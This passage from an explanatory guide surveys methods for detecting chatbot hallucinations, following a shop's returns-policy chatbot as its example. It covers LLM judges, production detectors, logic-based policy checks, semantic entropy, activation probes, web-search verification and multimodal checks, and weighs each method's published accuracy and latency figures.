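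Another approach measures how strongly the retrieved documents influenced each token. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that the documents should influence a supported token more than an invented one. A simple version of this test raises false alarms because the model can also draw on its own earlier words. Once an answer contains "30 days", a later sentence about the same limit can appear unsupported because the policy influenced it only indirectly. CORTEX traces the documents' influence through those earlier words. It needs access to the model's internal representations, which a shop that rents its model through an online service usually doesn't have.

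### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source text, the conversation and the answer, along with written instructions for scoring the answer. It returns a verdict and, if the operator wants one, an explanation. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) contains a prompt that has the judge score every sentence of the answer 0 or 1 for factual accuracy, relevance and compliance with company policy.

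The guide's sample returns policy shows why an operator might pay for a judge. The policy gives a full refund within 30 days, half the price from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that, so a customer who bought a kettle 48 days ago would get half the money back. A simple detector may pass the reply "can be returned within 60 days" because it matches a number in the policy, even though the reply doesn't tell the customer that the refund is only half the price. A judge can work out which refund rule applies to a 48-day-old purchase.

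The same guide shows how easily errors enter the examples used to teach a judge. In its sample of an accurate answer, the chatbot offers a full refund "because the shirt was ordered in the last 30 days". Neither the conversation nor the policy gives the order date, so the statement is ungrounded. The guide still labels the answer accurate and gives it to GPT-4o as a pattern for generating test cases.

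Judges can also respond to features that should make no difference. *LPG* (2026) tested models that check text against a list of rules, a task close to hallucination detection. Shuffling the rules lowered the accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a model built for this purpose, from 81.7% to 74.2%. In another test, the researchers deleted only the rule that a text broke, which made the text acceptable. DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of these cases, compared with 82% for Qwen3-4B, a general model, in its reasoning mode. DynaGuard seems to rely more on what violations usually look like than on the rules it is given. A judge with the same flaw might approve an answer of "30 days" after the shop had cut its return period to 14. The tested models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

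*Chain of Natural Language Inference* found that language models sometimes overlook details in a claim and assess only its general meaning. It therefore adds a second check of sentences that the judge has approved. Software picks out the names and other specific items in each sentence, and the judge has to rule on every one. If "60 days" is wrong, the judge is less likely to miss it when checking that detail separately than when checking a whole sentence about returns.

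Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models tend to rate their own outputs as correct, so it makes sense to use a different model as the judge. Human judges also make mistakes. When the same team examined 20 summaries on which GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed, they found that the humans were wrong on 11 and GPT-4 on nine. Most of the human errors were missed hallucinations, while GPT-4's errors were split almost evenly between misses and false alarms.

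### Microsoft's production service

Wang and colleagues describe a Microsoft service that combines three small detectors because each one misses too many hallucinations alone. The team wanted real-time checks that it could afford on heavy traffic, so it could not use an LLM judge for every answer.

The service starts with entity recognition, which finds names, dates, quantities and similar items in the answer that the source document doesn't support. This could catch "60 days", but in a sample of real hallucinations that the researchers examined, new entities accounted for only 5% of the errors that a reader could check against the source. An entailment model then compares the answer with the document, and a token classifier marks unsupported spans. GPT-4 labelled much of the training data for both models.

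A set of decision trees combines the entities and their confidence scores with the scores from the entailment model and the token classifier. The team trained the trees on about 10,000 examples, again labelled by GPT-4. They output one number, the likelihood that the text contains a hallucination, so an operator needs to set only one threshold. Microsoft set it to favour precision (the share of flags that are correct) over recall (the share of hallucinations flagged).

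The paper tests the separate detectors on 1,400 internal summaries, which outside contractors had labelled:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 49.6% | 39.7% | not given |
| Entailment model | 53.9% | 59.1% | 1.2 s |
| Token classifier | 61.0% | 66.8% | 1.3 s |
| GPT-4 as judge | 60.4% | 66.2% | 7.9 s |

The token classifier performed as well as GPT-4 and took about a sixth of the time. Its precision was 88.1% on a public set of 1,700 summaries, which shows how much precision depends on the data. The paper doesn't report results for the combined score on either set, so readers can't tell how much the decision trees added.

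When the service flags an answer, GPT-4 can rewrite it. The researchers tested one prompt that made GPT-4 reason at length and rewrite the whole text, which removed 66.0% of the hallucinations and used 587 output tokens on average. A second prompt had it rewrite only the faulty sentences, which removed 44.7% and used 130 tokens. The team chose the second prompt for production because it was faster, even though it removed fewer hallucinations.

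A human reviewer checked the service on 630 bullet points from summaries. The detector flagged 25 of them, and 15 of those flags were correct, a precision of 60%. Rewriting fixed 10 of those 15 hallucinations. The paper doesn't report how many hallucinations remained among the 605 points that the detector passed, so this test doesn't measure recall.

In one month of live traffic, the service flagged 3.2% of outputs, and detection took a median of 1.2 seconds. With rewriting switched on, the share of outputs blocked fell to 0.58%, but the slowest 2% of requests took at least 4.7 seconds longer. About four in five flagged outputs therefore reached users after a rewrite. Some of those rewrites probably still contained the error, since the reviewer found that a third of the rewrites in the smaller test failed.

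The paper reports that the detector's precision on live traffic was above 80%, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so this figure partly measures how well the small models reproduce GPT-4's labels. The human reviewer's figure of 60% is the better guide, although it is based on only 25 flags.

### OpenAI's check against a document store

OpenAI's open-source guardrail library includes a hallucination check that finds the relevant source text itself. The operator uploads reference documents to a searchable store. When the chatbot answers, a judge model searches the store for passages related to the answer's factual claims and returns a verdict with a confidence score. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* recommends starting with a confidence threshold of 0.7. The check flags claims that the documents contradict or don't support, and ignores opinions and questions.

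A second search can find the returns policy even if the chatbot's own search missed it. It can also find the shop's old 60-day page and cause the detector to approve the wrong answer. If the judge's reply is malformed, the check reports no hallucination and lets the answer through.

OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 of the companies' filings with the US financial regulator as source text. Half of the statements were unsupported or contradicted. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen bad statement a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

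| Judge model | AUC | Precision at 80% recall | Median delay | Slowest 5% take at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.854 | 73.2% | 34.1 s | 525.9 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.934 | 81.3% | 23.0 s | 59.3 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.870 | 78.5% | 7.1 s | 33.5 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.876 | 80.6% | 7.1 s | 43.2 s |

At 80% recall, the default model catches 120 of the 150 bad statements and wrongly flags about 29 of the 150 good ones. A typical request takes seven seconds, which is long for a customer chat, and one in 20 takes more than 43 seconds. OpenAI says leaving out the written explanation cuts the median delay by 40% on average. GPT-5 was slower and less accurate than the smaller GPT-5 mini, so a larger model isn't necessarily a better detector.

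Changing the threshold may not help much either. GPT-4.1's precision is 78.5% at 80%, 90% and 95% recall, which suggests that the model uses only a few distinct confidence values. That leaves little room for fine adjustment.

OpenAI also varied the size of the document store from 1 MB to 105 MB. The default model's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.802, the largest drop of the four models, although the documentation calls it the "most stable". GPT-5 had its highest AUC with the largest store, even though the documentation says its performance drops significantly at larger scales. OpenAI sensibly attributes the general decline to bigger stores containing more passages that resemble a claim but aren't relevant to it. The shop would do better to give the check a few current policy pages than its whole archive.

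The test statements were also easier to check than chatbot replies. Each was a single statement written for the test, while a reply can mix several claims with greetings and references to earlier messages.

### Rules and formal logic

The simplest check on "60 days" is a short program that finds any number followed by "days" in a reply about returns and compares it with 30. It runs almost instantly and behaves predictably, but it misses "two months". It would also flag a correct reply such as "we extended the limit to 60 days for furniture" unless someone had written a rule for furniture.

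Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon's Bedrock service extend this idea to whole policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the steps. Before launch, language models turn the policy document into variables and logical rules. The shop's rule might be that a return is allowed exactly when the number of days since purchase is 30 or less. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then compares the result with the rules.

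If the customer writes "I bought it 48 days ago" and the chatbot replies "Yes, you can return it", the translation contains the premise "days since purchase = 48" and the claim "return allowed". The rules contradict the claim, so the check returns INVALID and names the rule involved.

The original kettle reply is harder to check because the purchase date appears only in the photograph. A natural translation of "can be returned within 60 days" is therefore the premise "days since purchase is 60 or less" with the claim "return allowed". The claim is true on day 20 but false on day 45, so the solver returns SATISFIABLE, meaning that the claim is consistent with the premises but doesn't follow from them. It also shows one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. AWS suggests rewriting such an answer, asking the customer for the missing information, or sending the answer with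 a caveat. The shop should rewrite the answer or ask the customer, because an answer with a caveat would still contain the wrong number.

If the checks return several findings for one answer, the worst determines the overall result. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only report findings and don't block anything, so the application has to act on them. The checks support only English, can't check streamed answers, and cover only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may pass as valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

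AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees". The guarantee covers the solver's work but not the translation into logic, which language models do and can get wrong. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several AWS authors, tested small models on this translation. The best one, trained for the task, produced a logically equivalent formula on its first attempt for 44.1% of examples from a logic benchmark. To catch translation errors, Bedrock compares translations from different models and reports an ambiguity when too few agree.

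The logic catches errors that language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park with seasonal prices, a discount for older visitors and cheap credits that visitors can buy. A chatbot tells an older visitor that $35.40 is not enough to get in. The solver found a combination of cash and credits that covers entry for just under $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, had both approved the chatbot's answer.

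AWS advertised the product under the title *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). An and colleagues, almost all of them at AWS, tested it on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, running each pair three times. Their closest result to 99% is a "soundness" of 99.4%, but this is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%.

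The checks withheld approval from 548 of 558 wrong answers (98.2%), but also from 962 of 1,131 correct ones (85.1%). Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all answers classified correctly, was about 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge with extended reasoning, approved 49 wrong answers and 622 correct ones. The checks approved 10 wrong answers and 169 correct ones. Using the checks instead of the judge therefore held back about 12 more correct answers for each additional wrong answer stopped. That could be reasonable for a bank whose staff review every unapproved answer, but it would make the shop's chatbot nearly useless.

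The team created most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition from a correct one, so the results may not hold for the errors chatbots really make. Language models also wrote the logical rules in this test without human correction. In a separate case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. That study had only 62 test cases, and the team used some of them while making the corrections.

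The Ryanair study also shows how a correct answer can fail the check. The policy first says that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel, then lists exceptions later. The automatic translation turned that first sentence into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that a refund was due, the check reported the situation as impossible.

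Automated Reasoning checks add five to 15 seconds on average, and AWS charges for every validation request, whatever the result. Their explanations can help a model revise a rejected answer, but repeated revision is risky with a lenient checker. An and colleagues let a model revise its answers up to ten times, using each checker's feedback. The source text couldn't answer 14 of the test questions. Automated Reasoning checks eventually approved an answer to one of these, a panel of three LLM judges approved answers to nine, and a single LLM judge approved answers to all 14.

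### When the source text is the problem

All of these methods compare an answer with the text the search step supplied. If the search returns the kettle's warranty page instead of the returns policy, even a correct answer about returns will look unsupported. Without the policy, the chatbot may also invent an answer, which the guardrail then has to catch.

The software can check the retrieved text before the model writes anything. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define text as sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question, so the check needs only the question and the retrieved passages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, classified 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases correctly. In the shop, a verdict of "insufficient" could trigger another search or a fixed message with a link to the policy. *MARA* (2026) uses the labels "sufficient",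 "partially sufficient" and "insufficient", and has a model describe what is missing to guide the next search.

Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient source text would be too strict for some chatbots. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, partly because their training had covered some of the facts. Combining the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence raised the share of correct answers, among the questions the model answered, by 2% to 10%. The shop has good reason to be stricter, because its returns policy is not general knowledge and only luck would make a guess of "30 days" correct if the model hadn't seen the policy.

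The definition of sufficient text deliberately includes text that contains an incorrect answer, so the shop's old 60-day page passes the check. If the search finds both the old page and the new one, a detector that accepts support from any chunk would approve "60 days" because the old page supports it. Joren and colleagues count contradictory text as insufficient, so their check should flag the conflict. If the search finds only the old page, the shop has to fix the problem itself. It can remove expired pages from its index, or store an expiry date with each page and have the search step skip expired ones.

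## What can be checked when there is no source text?

Suppose the customer with the kettle asks the shop's chatbot when the manufacturer was founded. The shop's documents don't mention it, so the chatbot answers "1952" from the model's training. A groundedness check can't judge this date. A detector can still look for signs of model uncertainty about the date, or for outside evidence, usually on the web.

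### Asking the same question again

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Repeated answers should mostly agree if the training data covered the fact well, and vary if the model is guessing. A detector can generate several answers to the same question and compare them, which requires no documents or access to the model's internals.

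*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is an early detector based on this idea. It collects 20 extra answers and compares each sentence of the original answer with all of them. In one version, a language model checks whether each extra answer supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score. Another version uses an entailment model for the comparison.

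The team tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, a model that is now obsolete. Human annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have had a precision of 73%. The passages averaged eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with each of the 20 extra answers takes about 160 comparisons per passage. An operator can generate the extra answers in parallel to limit the delay, but still has to pay for them. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) describes a later version that compares individual facts instead of sentences, which makes errors easier to correct.

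### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning, as "1952" and "The company began in 1952" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. The detector then calculates the entropy of the groups:

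H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the model answers the question about the manufacturer ten times, giving 1952 seven times, 1925 twice and 1961 once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if they all differ. The operator picks a threshold between these two values.

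This score measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not the quality of one answer. If the chatbot had sent the customer "1961", the entropy would still be 0.80, even though nine of the ten answers disagreed with it. SelfCheckGPT compares the other answers with the one the chatbot gave, so it would give "1961" a worse score than "1952".

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with ten answers per question on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning and 0.5 for random guessing. For longer text, their software splits a passage into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and collects three new answers to each question. They tried this on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote.

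Disagreement between answers doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Ambiguous questions cause the same problem. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how many people sit on a criminal jury, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

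### Later tests of resampling and semantic entropy

A later test found semantic entropy much less accurate than the 2024 experiment did. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four small open models. On question answering, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.63 to 0.74. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were according to the model that generated them, reached 0.67 to 0.76 and needs only one answer. The test doesn't directly repeat the 2024 experiment, because it used five extra answers instead of ten and some of the questions were multiple choice or came with a passage. It does suggest that an operator should try perplexity before generating extra answers.

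Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two of their question sets supplied no source text. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.51, close to guessing, on the set about finance and law, and 0.62 on a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions.

A signal based on token probabilities did better on the finance and law questions, with an AUC of 0.72. For GPT-5.4, it measured only how much the average token probability varied between answers. For example, ten answers might give the same date but with noticeably different probabilities.

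The BNY team grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text, rather than by entailment. "December 15, 2022" and "December 15, 2021" may have almost identical embeddings, whereas an entailment model should separate them. The grouping method may therefore explain part of semantic entropy's poor result.

In long answers, one error can make the next harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims by four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that came first in a run, and the follow-on claims were nearly four times as common. If a chatbot has already invented a founder for the kettle company, an invented home town for that founder follows naturally, and the model may produce it with little sign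 of uncertainty.

### Probes that read a model's activations

As a model generates text, its layers compute lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations for a token and estimates the probability that the token is part of a hallucination. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. This takes little time. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.3 seconds.

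*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes designed for answers several paragraphs long. The probes target entities such as names, dates and citations, because a probe can flag an invented date as soon as it appears.

To train the probes, the researchers had models write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. The researchers also built a stronger version that adds small trainable adapters to the model. These adapters can change what the model writes, so the training can include a penalty for such changes.

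The table gives recall for Llama 3.3 70B when each detector wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities:

| Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |

The comparison on long answers probably makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. The same web-searching method labeled both the training and test data, so the probes could learn its patterns, including its mistakes. Semantic entropy has no training stage, so it couldn't benefit in this way. The probes can also miss an error that contains no invented entity, such as crediting a real founder with starting the wrong real company.

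Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop answers while the model was writing them. If the probe's score for any token passed a threshold, the software ended the answer and replaced it with an abstention. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stopping risky answers raised that accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes aren't reliable enough for production.

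A probe may also fail on material unlike its training data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. With Llama 2 7B, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. The team also found a shortcut in the training data, where 86% of the model's answers to one type of task contained hallucinations. A rule that flagged every answer to that task had an AUC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 of a specialised detector.

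Both of those datasets supplied source text, so the failure may not fully apply to answers from memory. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked on medical answers that were not in their training data, although those answers were similar to the training data in length and style. The shop would need to test a probe on its own customers' chats before relying on it.

### Closed models

A company that uses a closed model through an API usually can't run a probe on it, just as it can't use CORTEX, because the API returns the text and sometimes the token probabilities, but not the activations. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges this limit for a method that tracks errors through a model's reasoning. Even the probabilities may be incomplete. Pawar and colleagues could get the probability of each token GPT-5.4 chose, but not those of the alternatives.

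One workaround is to feed the finished answer to a separate open model and probe that model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, for answers that come with source passages. The probe takes under half a millisecond, so running the second model takes nearly all the time.

Obeso and colleagues found that probes can also work without source text when they read answers from a different model. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when they read their own model's answers. The probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model reading them lacks the facts needed to recognise true answers. That matters for the shop, because a model it can afford to host will probably be weaker than the one it rents.

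The operator can also buy an uncertainty score as a service. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* shows a support chatbot whose guardrail replaces any answer that scores below 0.7. In one example, a customer asks for a phone number that isn't in the policy document, and the chatbot replies that it can't provide one. This harmless answer scores 0.45, so the guardrail replaces it. NVIDIA presents the replacement as a success and reports no accuracy test.

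### Checking claims by web search

A guardrail can also search the live web for evidence. It extracts the claims from the answer, runs searches for each one, and has a language model decide whether the results support that claim. For the kettle question, a search might find the manufacturer's history page.

This is slow because one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a model, according to Obeso and colleagues. They therefore consider the approach unsuitable for checking an answer as the model writes it. OpenAI's check typically took seven seconds per statement, even though it searched only a prepared document store. Checking several claims on the open web would probably take at least as long, even if the searches ran in parallel.

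Obeso and colleagues' accuracy test of their labelling method suggests how well such a search works. They inserted 904 factual errors into 100 passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, found 729 of the errors (80.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At that rate, an answer with 20 correct names and dates would produce about three false alarms. Newer models probably do better, but a small kettle manufacturer may be harder to look up than the subjects of Wikipedia articles.

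*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) names search speed and gaps in coverage as the main obstacles to real-time use. When a search fails because of a gap in coverage, the operator has to decide how to treat the result. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if the search found too little information about it. A guardrail that followed the same rule would block true statements about obscure subjects. The shop could instead send the date with a note saying that it couldn't confirm the date. A guardrail can also pass a wrong date that several websites have copied, because the search finds plenty of support for it.

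### When a model repeats the same false answer

The main objection to uncertainty signals is that a model can be consistently wrong. If the manufacturer started in 1952 and the model answers "1925" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Changing the threshold can't help, because any threshold that flags the wrong answer also flags every other unanimous answer. Farquhar and colleagues limited their method to errors that change from one attempt to the next, and Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

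In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. As models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The team sampled with less randomness than was used in most of the other tests described here, which makes agreement more likely.

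Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Some failure is inevitable because self-consistent errors have zero entropy by definition. The AUC can even fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, which gives them higher entropy than these errors. The results for probes are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that probes will fail. Probes trained on one question set and tested on another had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.92 on varying errors, but only 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

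Pawar and colleagues found that, depending on the dataset, between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their answers in one group. The highest rate came from summaries of financial texts filled with similar names and figures, and grouping by embeddings may have inflated it. Even at the lowest rate, which came from the ambiguous general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy could catch at most 61% of the hallucinations unless it also flagged every unanimous answer.

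*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined only wrong answers to questions that the same model consistently answers correctly when asked directly. The study used reworded prompts to produce these errors in three small models, which gave a high probability to between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers. These percentages cover only one kind of hallucination, so they aren't comparable with the BNY figures. None of these studies measured a live customer chatbot.

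Misleading patterns in the training data may make hallucinations harder to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested this using synthetic data with a false pattern of adjustable strength. As the pattern became stronger, most detectors, including perplexity and linear probes, lost precision sharply. A model that has learned a false pattern well can show the same internal signs as one that has learned a fact.

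### Using checks that fail on different errors

Combining checks can help because they don't all miss the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. They therefore fed each answer to a second model and combined a probe on that model with the original probe. This raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when the probes were tested on a new question set.

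Token probabilities can also add information when all the sampled answers agree. Pawar and colleagues found that, on six of seven datasets, these probabilities typically showed more uncertainty for unanimous wrong answers than for unanimous correct ones. But between 21% and 56% of the unanimous wrong answers looked more certain than the median correct answer. A classifier trained on both token probabilities and differences in meaning came within 0.05 AUC of the best method in 20 of 26 comparisons. It needs labelled examples from the operator's own field, and it was weak on the financial summaries.

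Web search can catch a false answer that the model gives every time, because the result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Resampling can flag a guess about a subject that the web hardly covers. Both can miss popular misconceptions, since the model may have learned the error from the same pages the search finds.

If an operator saves time by searching only when the model seems uncertain, it will skip the check most likely to catch confident, consistent errors. The shop could instead always search for a safety recall before telling a customer that a kettle is safe to use, even if ten sampled answers agree. For questions about the manufacturer's history, it could use an uncertainty score that takes little compute.

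## How are answers about images, video and sound checked?

Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a receipt for a kettle, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, your toaster can be returned within 60 days." To catch the word "toaster", a guardrail has to extract information from the photograph and compare it with the reply. The same approach works for video and sound, but detectors make more mistakes with them, and the most thorough checks are too slow for a spoken conversation.

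### Object, attribute, relation and event errors

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, describe a detector for images, video and sound and divide hallucinations into four types. An object error names something that isn't there, such as a toaster. An attribute error gives a real object the wrong property, such as the wrong colour for the kettle. A relation error misstates a connection in space, time or cause, such as saying the kettle is to the left of a sink when it is to the right. An event error invents an action or reverses the order of two actions, such as saying the customer in a video switched on the kettle before filling it when the customer filled it first.

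Object errors were the easiest to detect in their tests, followed by attribute, event and relation errors. A detector can check a claim about an object by looking for that object, but to check a claim about a relation, it has to find at least two things and judge how they are connected.

All four types concern faithfulness to the image, clip or recording. A description can also get outside facts wrong. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that identifies the Louvre in Paris as the Egyptian pyramids. A tool that finds a pyramid in the picture would not catch this mistake, so the guardrail would also need a source of facts about landmarks, such as a web search.

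### Checking the word "toaster"

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the split-and-verify method for images in a system called UNIHD. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, splits the answer into claims, such as "the item on the receipt is a toaster", and writes questions that would help settle each one. The questions determine which tools run.

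One of UNIHD's tools is an object detector, which takes a list of names and returns a box around each matching thing in the image. Another reads printed text, and a third searches the web. UNIHD has no separate tool for attributes such as colour, so the vision-language model answers questions about those itself.

The text reader matters most for the receipt. It might return "KETTLE 1.7L" and "03 MARCH", the first of which contradicts "toaster". The object detector would find neither a toaster nor a kettle, because the photograph shows only a piece of paper, so a guardrail that relied on it alone would flag the correct word as well as the wrong one.

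In the last step, the vision-language model receives the image, the claims and the tools' results, and labels each claim as hallucinated or not. With OpenAI's GPT-4V, UNIHD caught 85.3% of the hallucinated claims in a test of image descriptions and answers to questions about images. Given two worked examples but no tools, GPT-4V caught 80.0%. Precision was about 82% in both cases. The tools helped most with printed text and outside facts, and very little with attributes. GPT-4V is now obsolete, but it makes sense that a tool helps most when it supplies information the model lacks.

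The final judgment can be wrong even when a tool returns correct evidence. The UNIHD team shows a case where GPT-4V kept its original, wrong judgment despite such evidence. In the shop, the text reader could return "KETTLE" and the model could still approve "toaster". A simple program that compares product names would avoid this risk, but it would need a list of products and their synonyms.

The shop may not need a visual judge if the receipt has an order number. Software could read the number, fetch the order from the shop's database and add "kettle, bought 3 March" to the source text. A text detector could then check the product and the return period. This only works for facts in the database, so it wouldn't help with a photograph of a cracked lid.

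### OmniHallu's test on 10,000 samples

OmniHallu, from September 2026, extends UNIHD's method to video and sound. Its test set contains 10,000 samples. In 60% of them, a model describes an image, a video or a recording, much as a chatbot does when a customer uploads a file. In the other 40%, a model generates one of these from a written prompt.

Three annotators labelled every claim, and the team kept a sample only if all three agreed, which removed about 24% of the initial samples. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than real traffic, where some claims are disputable. The hallucination rate was 42.8% overall and 39.2% for descriptions. Both figures are high because the dataset was built to test detectors, so they don't estimate how often a customer chatbot is wrong.

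OmniHallu first has GPT-4.1 split the description into claims. For images, an object detector checks the object claims, and three vision-language models (GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-78B) check the attributes, relations and events. For video, GPT-4.1 turns each claim into a question about the clip, and three models answer it. Three audio models do the same for sound. Each checking model has one vote, and GPT-5.2 then chooses the final label based on the result of the vote and each model's evidence.

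The table only covers descriptions. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for hallucinated claims and one for correct claims, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything.

| Measure | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims caught (recall) | 81.3% | 75.4% | 72.1% |
| Correct claims wrongly flagged | 17.3% | 23.1% | 26.6% |
| Macro-F1 with GPT-5.2 deciding | 83.0 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
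| Macro-F1 with GPT-4.1 deciding | 78.4 | 71.8 | 67.6 |
| Macro-F1 of the best earlier method tested | 78.9 | 70.1 | 66.3 |

The false alarms would be a serious problem for a guardrail that blocks answers. Image descriptions in the dataset contain about four claims on average. If the detector's errors are independent, a guardrail that blocked every answer with a flagged claim would block about 53% of fully correct four-claim answers.

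Yang and colleagues also report a precision of 84.7% for images, which doesn't fit their other figures. If 39.2% of the claims were hallucinated, the recall and false positive rate in the table would give a precision of about 75%. The test claims may have contained more hallucinations than the dataset as a whole. Either way, an operator should not expect 84.7% on its own traffic.

Much of OmniHallu's advantage comes from GPT-5.2. For images, the best earlier method was UNIHD running on GPT-4.1, which scored 78.9. OmniHallu scored 83.0 with GPT-5.2 but 78.4 with GPT-4.1. Switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-4.1 cut its lead from 7.0 points to 1.7 for video and from 7.8 to 1.3 for sound. The earlier method in those two cases was a single model checking the claims without tools, so even the smaller leads may reflect OmniHallu's use of several models.

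The score for images fell from 83.0 to 75.0 without splitting into claims, and to 77.6 without voting. All of these versions presumably used GPT-5.2 for the final decision, so the results don't show how much each step would add to a cheaper system.

### Why video and sound are harder

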